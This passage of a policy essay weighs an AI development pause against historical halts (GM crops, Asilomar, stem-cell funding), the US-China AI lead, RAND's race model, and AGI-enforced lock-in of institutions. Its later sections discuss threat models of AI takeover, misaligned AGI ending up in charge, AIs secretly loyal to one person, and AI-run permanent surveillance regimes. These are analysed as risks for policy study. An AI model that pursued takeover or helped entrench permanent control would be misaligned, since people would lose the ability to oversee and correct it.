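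There is a good case that European governments did what their voters wanted. In a 2010 survey for the Commission, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. When governments got the right to ban cultivation in 2015, most did. Many people also objected for reasons that had little to do with food safety, such as the power of large seed companies or the worry that herbicide-tolerant crops would lead farmers to spray more. The 2026 regulation still treats herbicide use as a reason for caution.

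One argument that the halt outlived its reasons is that the five governments had demanded labeling and tracing, and they had both by 2004. The evidence on safety also improved. In 2010 the Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Public concern seems to have declined as well. In 2010, 66 percent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients in food, while in 2019, 27 percent chose them as one of their main concerns about food. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real decline may be smaller.

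Public opinion is also hard to use as independent evidence, since the halt may have influenced it. Europeans had few chances to see GM crops growing nearby or to buy food made from them, and politicians who kept blocking the crops implied there was something to fear.

The evidence on crops with genes from other species fits the democratic explanation fairly well, at least until the mid-2010s. The case for hysteresis is much stronger with gene editing. Legislators in 2001 were not thinking of CRISPR, and the Commission had found their law unsuitable by 2021, but the law will still apply until 2028.

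It's harder to say whether Europeans are worse off. They have been able to import GM products, and their farmers have remained productive without growing many GM crops. But some farmers have missed out on useful varieties, and Europe has lost research and companies that may not come back. The halt made a large GM crop industry in Europe much less likely, but whether that was a loss depends partly on how much weight to give to people's wishes about how their food is grown.

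### What would decide how an AI pause ends

The simplest protection against a pause that lasts too long is an expiry date. If the halt in the two-threshold example expired every year unless 65 members voted to renew it, it would end in year 3, when support fell to 50. Opponents would need only 36 votes to block renewal, instead of 65 to repeal the halt.

But an expiry date can end a pause too early. Even if 60 percent of a parliament thought AI was still too dangerous, development would resume. This matters more for AI than for crops, because a mistaken ban on a potato can be reversed, while a disaster with superintelligence might be permanent. A compromise would be to require a simple majority for renewal, so that neither side benefits from inaction.

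Another approach is to state what has to happen before development resumes. The scientists of 1974 did this, and they also arranged a meeting where somebody would have to make a decision. The five European governments stated a condition too, and the EU met it, but opponents could still obstruct each new crop. A condition for resuming AI development would therefore need to specify who judges whether developers have met it and what developers may do once they have. The pause would also need to allow research that could help meet the condition. A ban on every experiment on advanced AI would recreate the difficulty at Asilomar, where scientists needed the forbidden experiments to measure the danger.

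Who gains if the pause continues also matters. The people who stopped work in 1974 were eager to resume and had the expertise to show when a rule had become unnecessary. The European governments that blocked GM crops gave up little by waiting. An AI pause would probably give some groups reasons to prolong it and others reasons to end it. Companies that already sold capable models might welcome rules that kept out new competitors, and workers might want to keep jobs that automation would take. But developers would lose enormous potential revenue, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals, as they did when the United States limited funding for stem-cell research.

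Because of these pressures, an AI pause would be at least as likely to end too soon as to last too long, although Bostrom worries about badly run pauses of both kinds. One way to reduce both risks may be to lift restrictions selectively, as the NIH did under the American guidelines. It relaxed the rules for K-12 once it had good evidence about that strain, and kept stricter ones for experiments it understood less well. Governments could likewise let developers resume particular kinds of AI work as evidence of their safety improved, while keeping the most dangerous work on hold.

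## Stem cells, the United States and China: who leads after a slowdown

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any cell type in the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. An American team had been the first to isolate them, in 1998, and many people feared the United States would now fall behind countries with looser rules. People have the same fear about a pause in AI development that China doesn't join.

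### What the stem-cell limits did

The policy allowed federal money to pay for research on existing colonies of cells, known as cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them less useful for medicine. Companies, states and private donors could still fund any research they liked, but a scientist who also had federal money had to keep the federally funded work in a separate laboratory from the rest.

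In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, to estimate what Americans would have published on embryonic stem cells without the policy. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, but the government didn't restrict money for RNA interference. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 papers on RNA interference, separating authors in the United States from those elsewhere. If American work fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

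Overall, American stem-cell research output was 35 to 40 percent below the level the comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, with the largest gap, about 60 percent, in 2003. It then fell to an average of 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions were still behind in 2007. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues also did better, since their joint output fell only in 2001. State governments helped only after the recovery had begun, awarding their first grants in December 2005.

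Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. Americans contributed to 34 percent of the 1,847 embryonic stem-cell papers published from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* likewise found no decline in the American share. These results conflict with the earlier study less than they seem to, because scientists published only 42 papers in the five years after the 1998 discovery, and even a large shortfall then would hardly change the American share of all 1,847. The United States seems to have lost ground for a few years and then regained it, even though the limits stayed in force until 2009.

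Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described stem-cell research as a good field to enter because of American reluctance. South Korea and Israel produced larger shares of the embryonic stem-cell papers (5 and 4 percent) than of the papers on RNA interference (2 and 1 percent), but neither came close to replacing the United States.

Countries with stricter rules did worse. Ten of them, including Germany, Japan and France, together produced 11 percent of the embryonic stem-cell papers but 25 percent of those on RNA interference. These countries are probably a better guide to an AI pause than the American case. American scientists kept their place because they could find other funding, but other funding would not let a company get around a ban on training large models.

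### How far ahead is the United States?

A country's lead in AI is how many months or years its capabilities are ahead of the next country's. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure it. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the abilities the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

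Most published figures on the gap between American and Chinese models describe the past. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

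In September, Western experts generally put the U.S. lead in AI at around six months, according to Volz and Metz (2026) in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) estimated up to nine in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Six months is therefore a reasonable round figure for late 2026, though it may be a little low.

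Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index calls it "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reported. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months, especially on tests where all the leading models do well. On one set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78.

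The gap also depends on the kind of work. Kimi K3 beat every American model in a ranking of web-page design. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes later tests by the British and American governments of the model's ability to attack computer systems. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

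The American lead has probably shrunk since early 2025. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are now Chinese, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Chip controls and withheld models

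For several years the United States and its allies have kept China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the leaders throughout. The controls may do little, or China might have caught up without them. Researchers can't easily tell which, because they have no similar technology unaffected by the controls to use as a comparison, as RNA interference was for stem cells.

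The controls may matter more for how much AI China can use than for how good its best model is. A country with a seventh of another's chips can run only about a seventh as many copies of an equally capable model, which would be a serious handicap if AI did most research or fought wars. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. If they invest heavily enough, they may keep using those chips even after the controls end, much as airlines stayed in Frankfurt after Germany reunified.

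In 2026 the American government also restricted its own companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The blogger scaling01 makes a plausible guess that legal uncertainty led American companies to hold back still stronger models that summer, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

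A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so limits on release probably shrink its visible lead more than its real one. The limits may even slow the follower by denying it access to the model for distillation, which improves a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese companies.

### What a one-sided pause does to the lead

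A simple calculation shows why the follower's dependence on the leader matters so much. Let L be the lead in months before a one-sided pause, d the length of the pause in months, and s the fraction by which the follower slows down because it has less to learn from the leader. After the pause, the lead is

L − (1 − s) × d.

If s is 0, the follower continues at full speed, and if s is 1, it stops too. The table starts from a six-month lead, and a negative number means the former leader is behind. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured s.

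| Length of the pause | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 5.25 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | −6 months | 0 | 3.6 months |
| 10 years | −114 months | −54 months | −18 months |

A pause of a few weeks, like the one Anthropic announced, therefore barely reduces the United States' lead, whatever the value of s. A one-year pause might or might not end that lead. After a ten-year pause, the United States would still be ahead only if China had slowed by more than 95 percent, which is hard to believe because China has its own researchers, its own chip industry and dozens of AI companies.

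The value of s would probably change during a pause. At first, Chinese developers could still learn from six months' worth of American models and published methods, so they might hardly slow down. Once they caught up, they would have to develop new methods themselves. If s were 0 for the first six months and 0.5 for the next six, China would finish a one-year pause three months ahead, rather than level as it would if s were 0.5 throughout.

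The follower may also need more than six months to make the progress that the leader made in six. By projecting past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. The range for this projected gap is roughly nine to 14 months. But the projection assumes that Chinese companies can keep learning from new American models, which a pause would prevent.

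If the United States kept building data centers during a pause, its companies could use the idle chips to catch up quickly afterward. A halt to chip production would remove this advantage.

### How a small lead could become a large one

People disputed who owned the telephone, and the world's nuclear industry changed leaders, but neither event gave anyone lasting control over everyone else. A change of leader in AI would alter the long-run outcome only if the new leader gained an advantage that others couldn't later copy or take back, and used it differently than the old leader would have.

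Forethought has studied how one country might outgrow the rest of the world after AI takes over most work. This scenario depends on growth accelerating. Suppose two economies follow the same path, six months apart. How much larger is the leader?

| Pace of growth | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 1.015 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 times |
| Doubling every three months | 4 times |
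| Doubling every month | 64 times |

A six-month lead is worth far more at some times than at others. A country 64 times as productive as its nearest rival could dominate the world without conquering anyone.

Growth can't speed up forever. Once the leader runs short of land, energy or materials, the follower can catch up, so the advantage would become permanent only if the leader had already used it to claim scarce resources or hold its rivals back. No national economy has ever doubled in a few months. Robots still have to build factories and power stations, which takes time, and a rival government that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could. A six-month lead could become decisive, but the argument doesn't show that this is likely.

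### Are most technologies races?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people use the word "race" too easily. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, and Detroit became a center of car manufacturing, but neither invention gave its pioneers lasting power over other countries. All developed countries now have electricity, cars and computers. Even in military technology, being slightly behind usually means having slightly worse equipment, as when the United States built stealth bombers and its enemies still had less advanced planes.

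Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if it suddenly began to improve itself so fast that a country with a six-month lead gained fusion power and starships overnight. But then nobody would have time to find and correct the AI's faults, and the winner would probably lose control of it. Alexander concludes that people can't consistently dismiss the danger of AI as science fiction and also insist that their country must win the race, because a delay does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and safety matters more than speed if it isn't.

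This is a good reply to people who hold both views, but it leaves out the cases in between. AI might transform an economy over two or three years, which is slow enough for developers to correct many mistakes but fast enough for a six-month lead to matter a lot. Alexander also wrote before GPT-5, and doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself while computing power was the main constraint. Computing power still limits progress, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the idea that AI will speed up its own development has become much less speculative.

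### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, presents a simple model of why two countries might both hurry even if both would be safer going slowly. The countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk.

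The country that builds AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as war, new weapons or an AI that nobody can control.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. One country's expected payoffs are then:

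| Choices | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 60 | 60 |
| It hurries alone | 66 | 46 |
| It goes slowly alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get 50, although they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country has no reason to hurry if it trusts the other to go slowly. But if it expects the other to hurry, it will hurry too, so the two governments still need to reassure each other. In general, the dilemma arises when

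(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by hurrying alone, before counting the danger. In effect, Alexander argues that A and B are close, because followers soon get the technology too. The left-hand side is then close to zero, so even a modest danger removes the dilemma.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. They can sustain an agreement more easily if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round and if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A country that cheats gets only a small chance of winning soon and gives up the benefits of cooperation for a long time. If so, an agreement should be easier to keep while AGI seems years away than when both governments expect it any month.

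Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. It assumes that exactly one country builds AGI first, that both countries have the same information and face the same payoffs, and that governments control what their companies do. In reality, the United States has a lead, and the two governments may disagree about the danger.

The model assumes that if either country hurries, both suffer the full cost c, even when the careful country builds AGI first. This is especially unfavorable to a one-sided slowdown, because going slowly alone then makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that the danger arises only if a hurried country gets there first. With the same numbers, a country that goes slowly alone gets 44 − 0.7c, compared with 60 − c if both hurry, so going slowly alone is better once c exceeds about 53. Someone who thinks careless development could kill everyone would put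 c far higher. Restraint can then make sense even if the rival refuses to join, provided the careful country still has a reasonable chance of being first.

### Would one leader be better than another?

In the United States, many people who oppose a one-sided pause say a democracy should lead. Elections, courts and a free press do restrain American governments to some extent. China has one-party rule and extensive censorship, and has held Uyghurs in camps. CAISI, an American agency, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop cyberattacks.

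But these differences may be a poor guide to how either country would behave with superintelligence. If Keller's worry about full automation is right, courts and elections may restrain a president less once the government no longer needs its citizens' labor. American leadership might mean control by a few companies, or by whichever president was in office. And people in other countries, such as India and Nigeria, don't vote for either government.

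Chinese companies have been more willing to publish their models' weights, which makes misuse easier but also makes it harder for one company or government to keep the technology to itself. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Power might therefore be less concentrated among companies in China, although the Communist Party has authority over all of them.

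Alexander thinks the leader's identity would matter surprisingly little if AI remained under control. He argues that governments detain people because they fear revolt, and a ruler with superintelligence would have no such fear. He also expects so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could afford to let others live well. This seems too optimistic. Rulers also persecute people over religion or out of hatred, and MacAskill worries that sadists are more common among likely dictators than in the general population. But Alexander doesn't need this optimism for his main point, which is that the choice between two tolerable leaders may matter less than whether humanity survives.

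Suppose, for example, that a disaster is worth 0 and a future without one is worth 100 if the preferred country leads and 80 if the other does. Without a pause, the preferred country will lead and the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent, so the expected value is 80. A one-sided pause raises this chance to 85 percent but gives the other country a 30 percent chance of taking the lead. A future without a disaster is then worth 94 on average, and 85 percent of 94 is 79.9, so the pause leaves the expected value almost unchanged. If the other country's leadership were worth 95 instead of 80, the pause would raise the expected value to about 84. If it were worth 50, the pause would lower it to about 72.

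People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about a one-sided pause because they judge the other country differently. A Chinese official making the same calculation would probably swap the values assigned to the two countries. The example may also overstate the benefit of the pause, since American caution reduces the risk much less if a less careful Chinese developer develops advanced AI first.

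### Slowing down together

If both countries pause for the same length of time, the lead stays where it was. Neither has to decide whether it could tolerate the other leading, and the risk decreases in both countries. But a joint pause can still favor one side. During a one-year halt to training, a country short of chips could build up its supply, while the leader would gain little from its better training methods.

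Limited cheating need not be disastrous. If China secretly continued at a fifth of its normal pace during a one-year pause, it would gain 2.4 months, so a six-month American lead would shrink to 3.6 months. If it continued at full speed, the lead would be gone. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to catch every small experiment, but they would have to detect large training runs reliably. China would have even more reason to worry about cheating, since it is already behind and any American cheating would widen the gap.

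RAND's model likewise implies that an agreement needs a way for each side to show that it is keeping its word. Even if both countries believe AI is dangerous, each will want to hurry if it expects the other to cheat. China's many developers make checking harder, but all of them need large numbers of chips to train a leading model.

Expectations were low when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Volz and Metz reported that both governments saw AI as decisive for military and economic power and were deeply suspicious of each other. After the visit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that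 Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

An incident channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, and regular talks might build some of the trust a slowdown would need. But these steps fall far short of the verified deal between the two governments in *AI 2040*. Neither president has announced a limit on the pace of AI development, or a way to check whether the other country is keeping to one.

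## An AI-enforced constitution and the timing of lock-in

A lead in AI would shape the distant future only if the leader's power lasted, and rulers who sought lasting power have usually failed to achieve it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" collapsed after 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove the main causes of such collapses: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, disruptive inventions and revolt. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. If so, the institutions that exist at the AI transition might last, and a ten-year delay would change which institutions those are.

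Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history.

### Four steps to a permanent constitution

In the essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill retells the argument as a thought experiment. A government, company or alliance has become the world's dominant military power and wants its constitution to last forever. It takes four steps:

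1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs in charge still have the same goals after years of learning.

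MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1 percent chance of being damaged in a given year, independently of the others. If a computer compares three copies and keeps the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about one in 3,400. With five copies it is about one in 100,000, and with nine about one in 80 million.

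### Where the plan could fail

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government almost by default. Its board would decide what the AGI obeys, and a fast enough jump to superintelligence would leave everyone else far behind. If progress is slower, several countries may keep a share of power, and there may never be a dominant one. Each could still impose a permanent constitution at home. Two countries could also sign a treaty for AGI to enforce, but each would need to verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

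Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AGI has the goals its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier for an AGI that enforces a constitution than for AGI in general, since it needn't be smarter than people and a dominant power could ban less reliable rivals. But if the makers fail, ordinary politics probably won't resume, because AI systems with goals that nobody chose may end up in charge. Backup copies don't solve this problem, because they would misunderstand any clause that the original misunderstands.

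The constitution would still need interpretation. Hamilton thought it allowed a national bank in 1791 and Madison thought it didn't, so the two men would sometimes disagree if an AI could consult them both. New situations would be harder to judge. Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and people later learn to copy digital minds by the million. The original AGI would have to learn about this new world before judging it, and the order in which it learned things might affect its verdict. Its owners could brief many copies differently and compare their answers. They could also keep their civilization stable by banning troublesome lines of inquiry or halting technological change altogether, but it would lose a great deal as a result.

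Enforcement looks surprisingly affordable. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, or $876 if computing became 100 times cheaper. They think far less surveillance would be enough, as long as the regime could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about hacking, which might do worldwide damage if power were so centralized.

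Laws meant to protect people from powerful AI need an enforcer, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that this enforcer would be either another AI, whose concern for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself. A constitution therefore can't replace giving AI good goals.

Finally, lock-in requires somebody to want permanence. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution they couldn't later change. MacAskill is less reassured, because rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs. In the 13th century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. Rulers also don't have to make change impossible, because a regime can last just as long if the people in charge could change it but never do.

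These problems make a trillion-year constitution doubtful, and Finnveden and colleagues would put the odds that it is feasible only somewhat above even. But the case for or against delay needs far less time than that. In the earlier worked example, an improvement had to last only 990 years to make up for a one-year delay.

### Other ways to make power last

One of several other mechanisms MacAskill describes is very long life. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives alone might matter less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without aging, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

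Designing new minds could also cause lock-in. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, so a dictator could create citizens who sincerely love the regime and never need watching. Well-meaning parents and companies could cause a similar problem by building their own moral views into every new mind. If moral progress happens partly because each generation considers moral questions afresh, this would stop it.

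People might also edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could choose never to doubt. Commenters on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a shorter version of MacAskill's argument, object that self-modification looks more like faster evolution, and that people who keep the ability to change will outcompete those who give it up. That seems right in a competitive world, but a dominant power could give up that ability without being outcompeted, because it would have no competitors.

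The last mechanism for lock-in is space settlement. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output might be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, and defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the first division of space could last indefinitely. One commenter objects that no government could hold together an empire spread across many stars, since messages between them take years, but settlers who carried the same unchanging AGI wouldn't need frequent instructions.

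### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could secure its power forever in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can be fairly sure of surviving for ten years. It uses those years to make itself secure for another 20, and those 20 to make itself secure for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth for good.

Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. It has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. But it will fall eventually, because it faces the same 10 percent risk in every period. If the risk also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

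The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have passed it, if their Constitution shapes the institutions that a victorious United States gives to AGI. This complicates any plan for delay, because a government could use present-day AI to entrench itself during a pause and still be in power when superintelligence arrived.

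### How much will this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the expected variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 might put the chance of the good future at either 79 or 21 percent. Much about the future would be settled by then, but not everything. The one-third figure is a personal judgment, not the output of a model.

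People might also become more certain by discovering what was going to happen anyway. Someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of flourishing may think the outcome depends on what people do. Or they may be 90 percent sure that humanity has already missed its chance, in which case there is little left to influence. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* finds that allowing for this second possibility makes efforts to improve the future look about half as promising. The same possibility should also reduce the hopes and fears attached to a delay.

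### Can anybody predict the direction?

In the example, the 79 and the 21 still average 50, so MacAskill's argument remains open to the earlier objection that lasting effects may be as likely to be bad as good. For instance, immortal rulers might block every reform, or they might grow wise from centuries of mistakes.

MacAskill's best reply is that people already make such predictions when they try to prevent extinction or an AI takeover. If humans died out but other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization, and that if none did, there would be about an even chance of aliens settling our part of space. These estimates leave only about a 25 percent chance that it would stay empty. Preventing extinction therefore mostly affects *who* builds the future, and it is worth far less if nobody can say whether humans would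 do better than their replacements. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build a civilization of its own.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future but thinks its direction is unpredictable. It won't persuade a thorough skeptic, who can oppose a takeover simply because it might kill everyone alive. It also leaves some comparisons harder than others. Apart from the character of likely dictators, there are good reasons to expect a world dictatorship to be worse than the alternatives, because a dictator never has to answer a moral argument and people with different ideals lose the chance to compromise. It's much harder to say whether a world of immortals would be better than a world of mortals.

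In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, MacAskill's coauthor Fin Moorhouse suggests giving weight to long-run effects when someone can explain why they would be systematic. Anyone arguing for or against delay likewise has to explain why the long-run effects they claim would be systematic.

### Whose values would a delay preserve?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have seen as a problem. More than a dozen American states still banned marriage between Black and white people in the mid-1960s. If AI had been about to make the laws of 1965 permanent, a delay of a few years would have kept those bans from being locked in.

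But a later lock-in isn't always better, because who rules after a delay is close to random. In Germany, delaying lock-in from 1928 to 1938 would have meant locking in Hitler's government instead of an elected one, while delaying it from 1938 to 1948 would have avoided Hitler. A delay from 2030 to 2040 would span the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and Xi Jinping, born in 1953, would turn 87 in 2040. Both countries would probably have different leaders by then, and nobody knows who they would be.

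The argument that delay improves the odds is that people could use the time to prepare. They could work out what rights AI systems should have before anyone makes the answer permanent. Countries that now have little influence could build chip factories and gain some bargaining power. Governments could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and engineers could learn to detect an AI that is secretly loyal to one person. A participant in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* adds that a pause would allow time to improve how AI reasons about ethics. Another replies that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help with the work.

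Time alone doesn't bring these improvements, however, because people might learn a great deal during a delay and still change very little. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that researchers have known for decades of better voting methods than letting each voter name one candidate, yet major institutions have hardly adopted them because a new method would shift the balance of power.

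The case that delay worsens the odds is that the world is becoming less democratic. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use ratings by thousands of experts to track democracy around the world:

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
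| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

The two countries that lead in AI matter most here. China is among the lowest-rated countries in the world for democracy. The United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and Congress's power to restrain the president fell to its lowest level in over a century. American elections have held up much better so far.

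Some evidence points the other way. Brazil and Poland have reversed their declines, and the number of countries becoming more autocratic has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, although some left the list only because they had already become autocracies, as Russia and Türkiye did. The size of the decline also depends on the measure. Democracy has fallen 30 percent from its peak for the average person but only 10 percent from its peak for the average country, because several of the worst declines happened in very populous countries. Trends also reverse, and someone who extended the trend of the 1980s and 1990s would have predicted a much more democratic 2025.

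Even if nobody can forecast the next ten years, waiting through them might make the outcome worse on average, just as rerolling a die that shows a 5 loses 1.5 points on average. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun. He was discussing the aftermath of a global catastrophe, though, and ten ordinary years would leave most institutions in place. The larger danger may be a catastrophe during those years. A major war or pandemic could destroy democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative, and they would then make the permanent decisions.

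On present evidence, a delay in which governments did nothing else would probably make the rulers and institutions in place at the transition slightly worse, though this is very uncertain. Effective safeguards against coups could easily outweigh that effect, so whether governments would use the time to build them matters much more.

### Postponing decisions instead of AI

AI makes nothing permanent until somebody uses it to do so. Governments could therefore let AI development continue and postpone only the irreversible decisions. People would get new medicines sooner, and they could settle the hardest questions later, with better advice.

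MacAskill suggests delaying claims to resources in space and giving every major new law or institution an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, similarly began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat.

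Expiry dates would matter more with AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could enforce an agreement forever, even if both sides came to regret it. The right period is hard to choose, because if AI made society change a hundred times faster, 19 calendar years would bring as much change as 1,900 years do now. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing.

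Moorhouse (2026) argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some decisions can't wait, just as homeowners have to buy insurance before lightning strikes. Two countries that don't know which of them will reach superintelligence first both have reason to promise to share its benefits, but once one has won, it has little reason to offer the other anything. MacAskill thinks a guaranteed 80 percent of a vast fortune is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. The deal has to be binding, and Forethought expects some agreements like this to need AI to arbitrate and enforce them. The two countries could bind themselves to share power and resources while leaving open how later generations use them.

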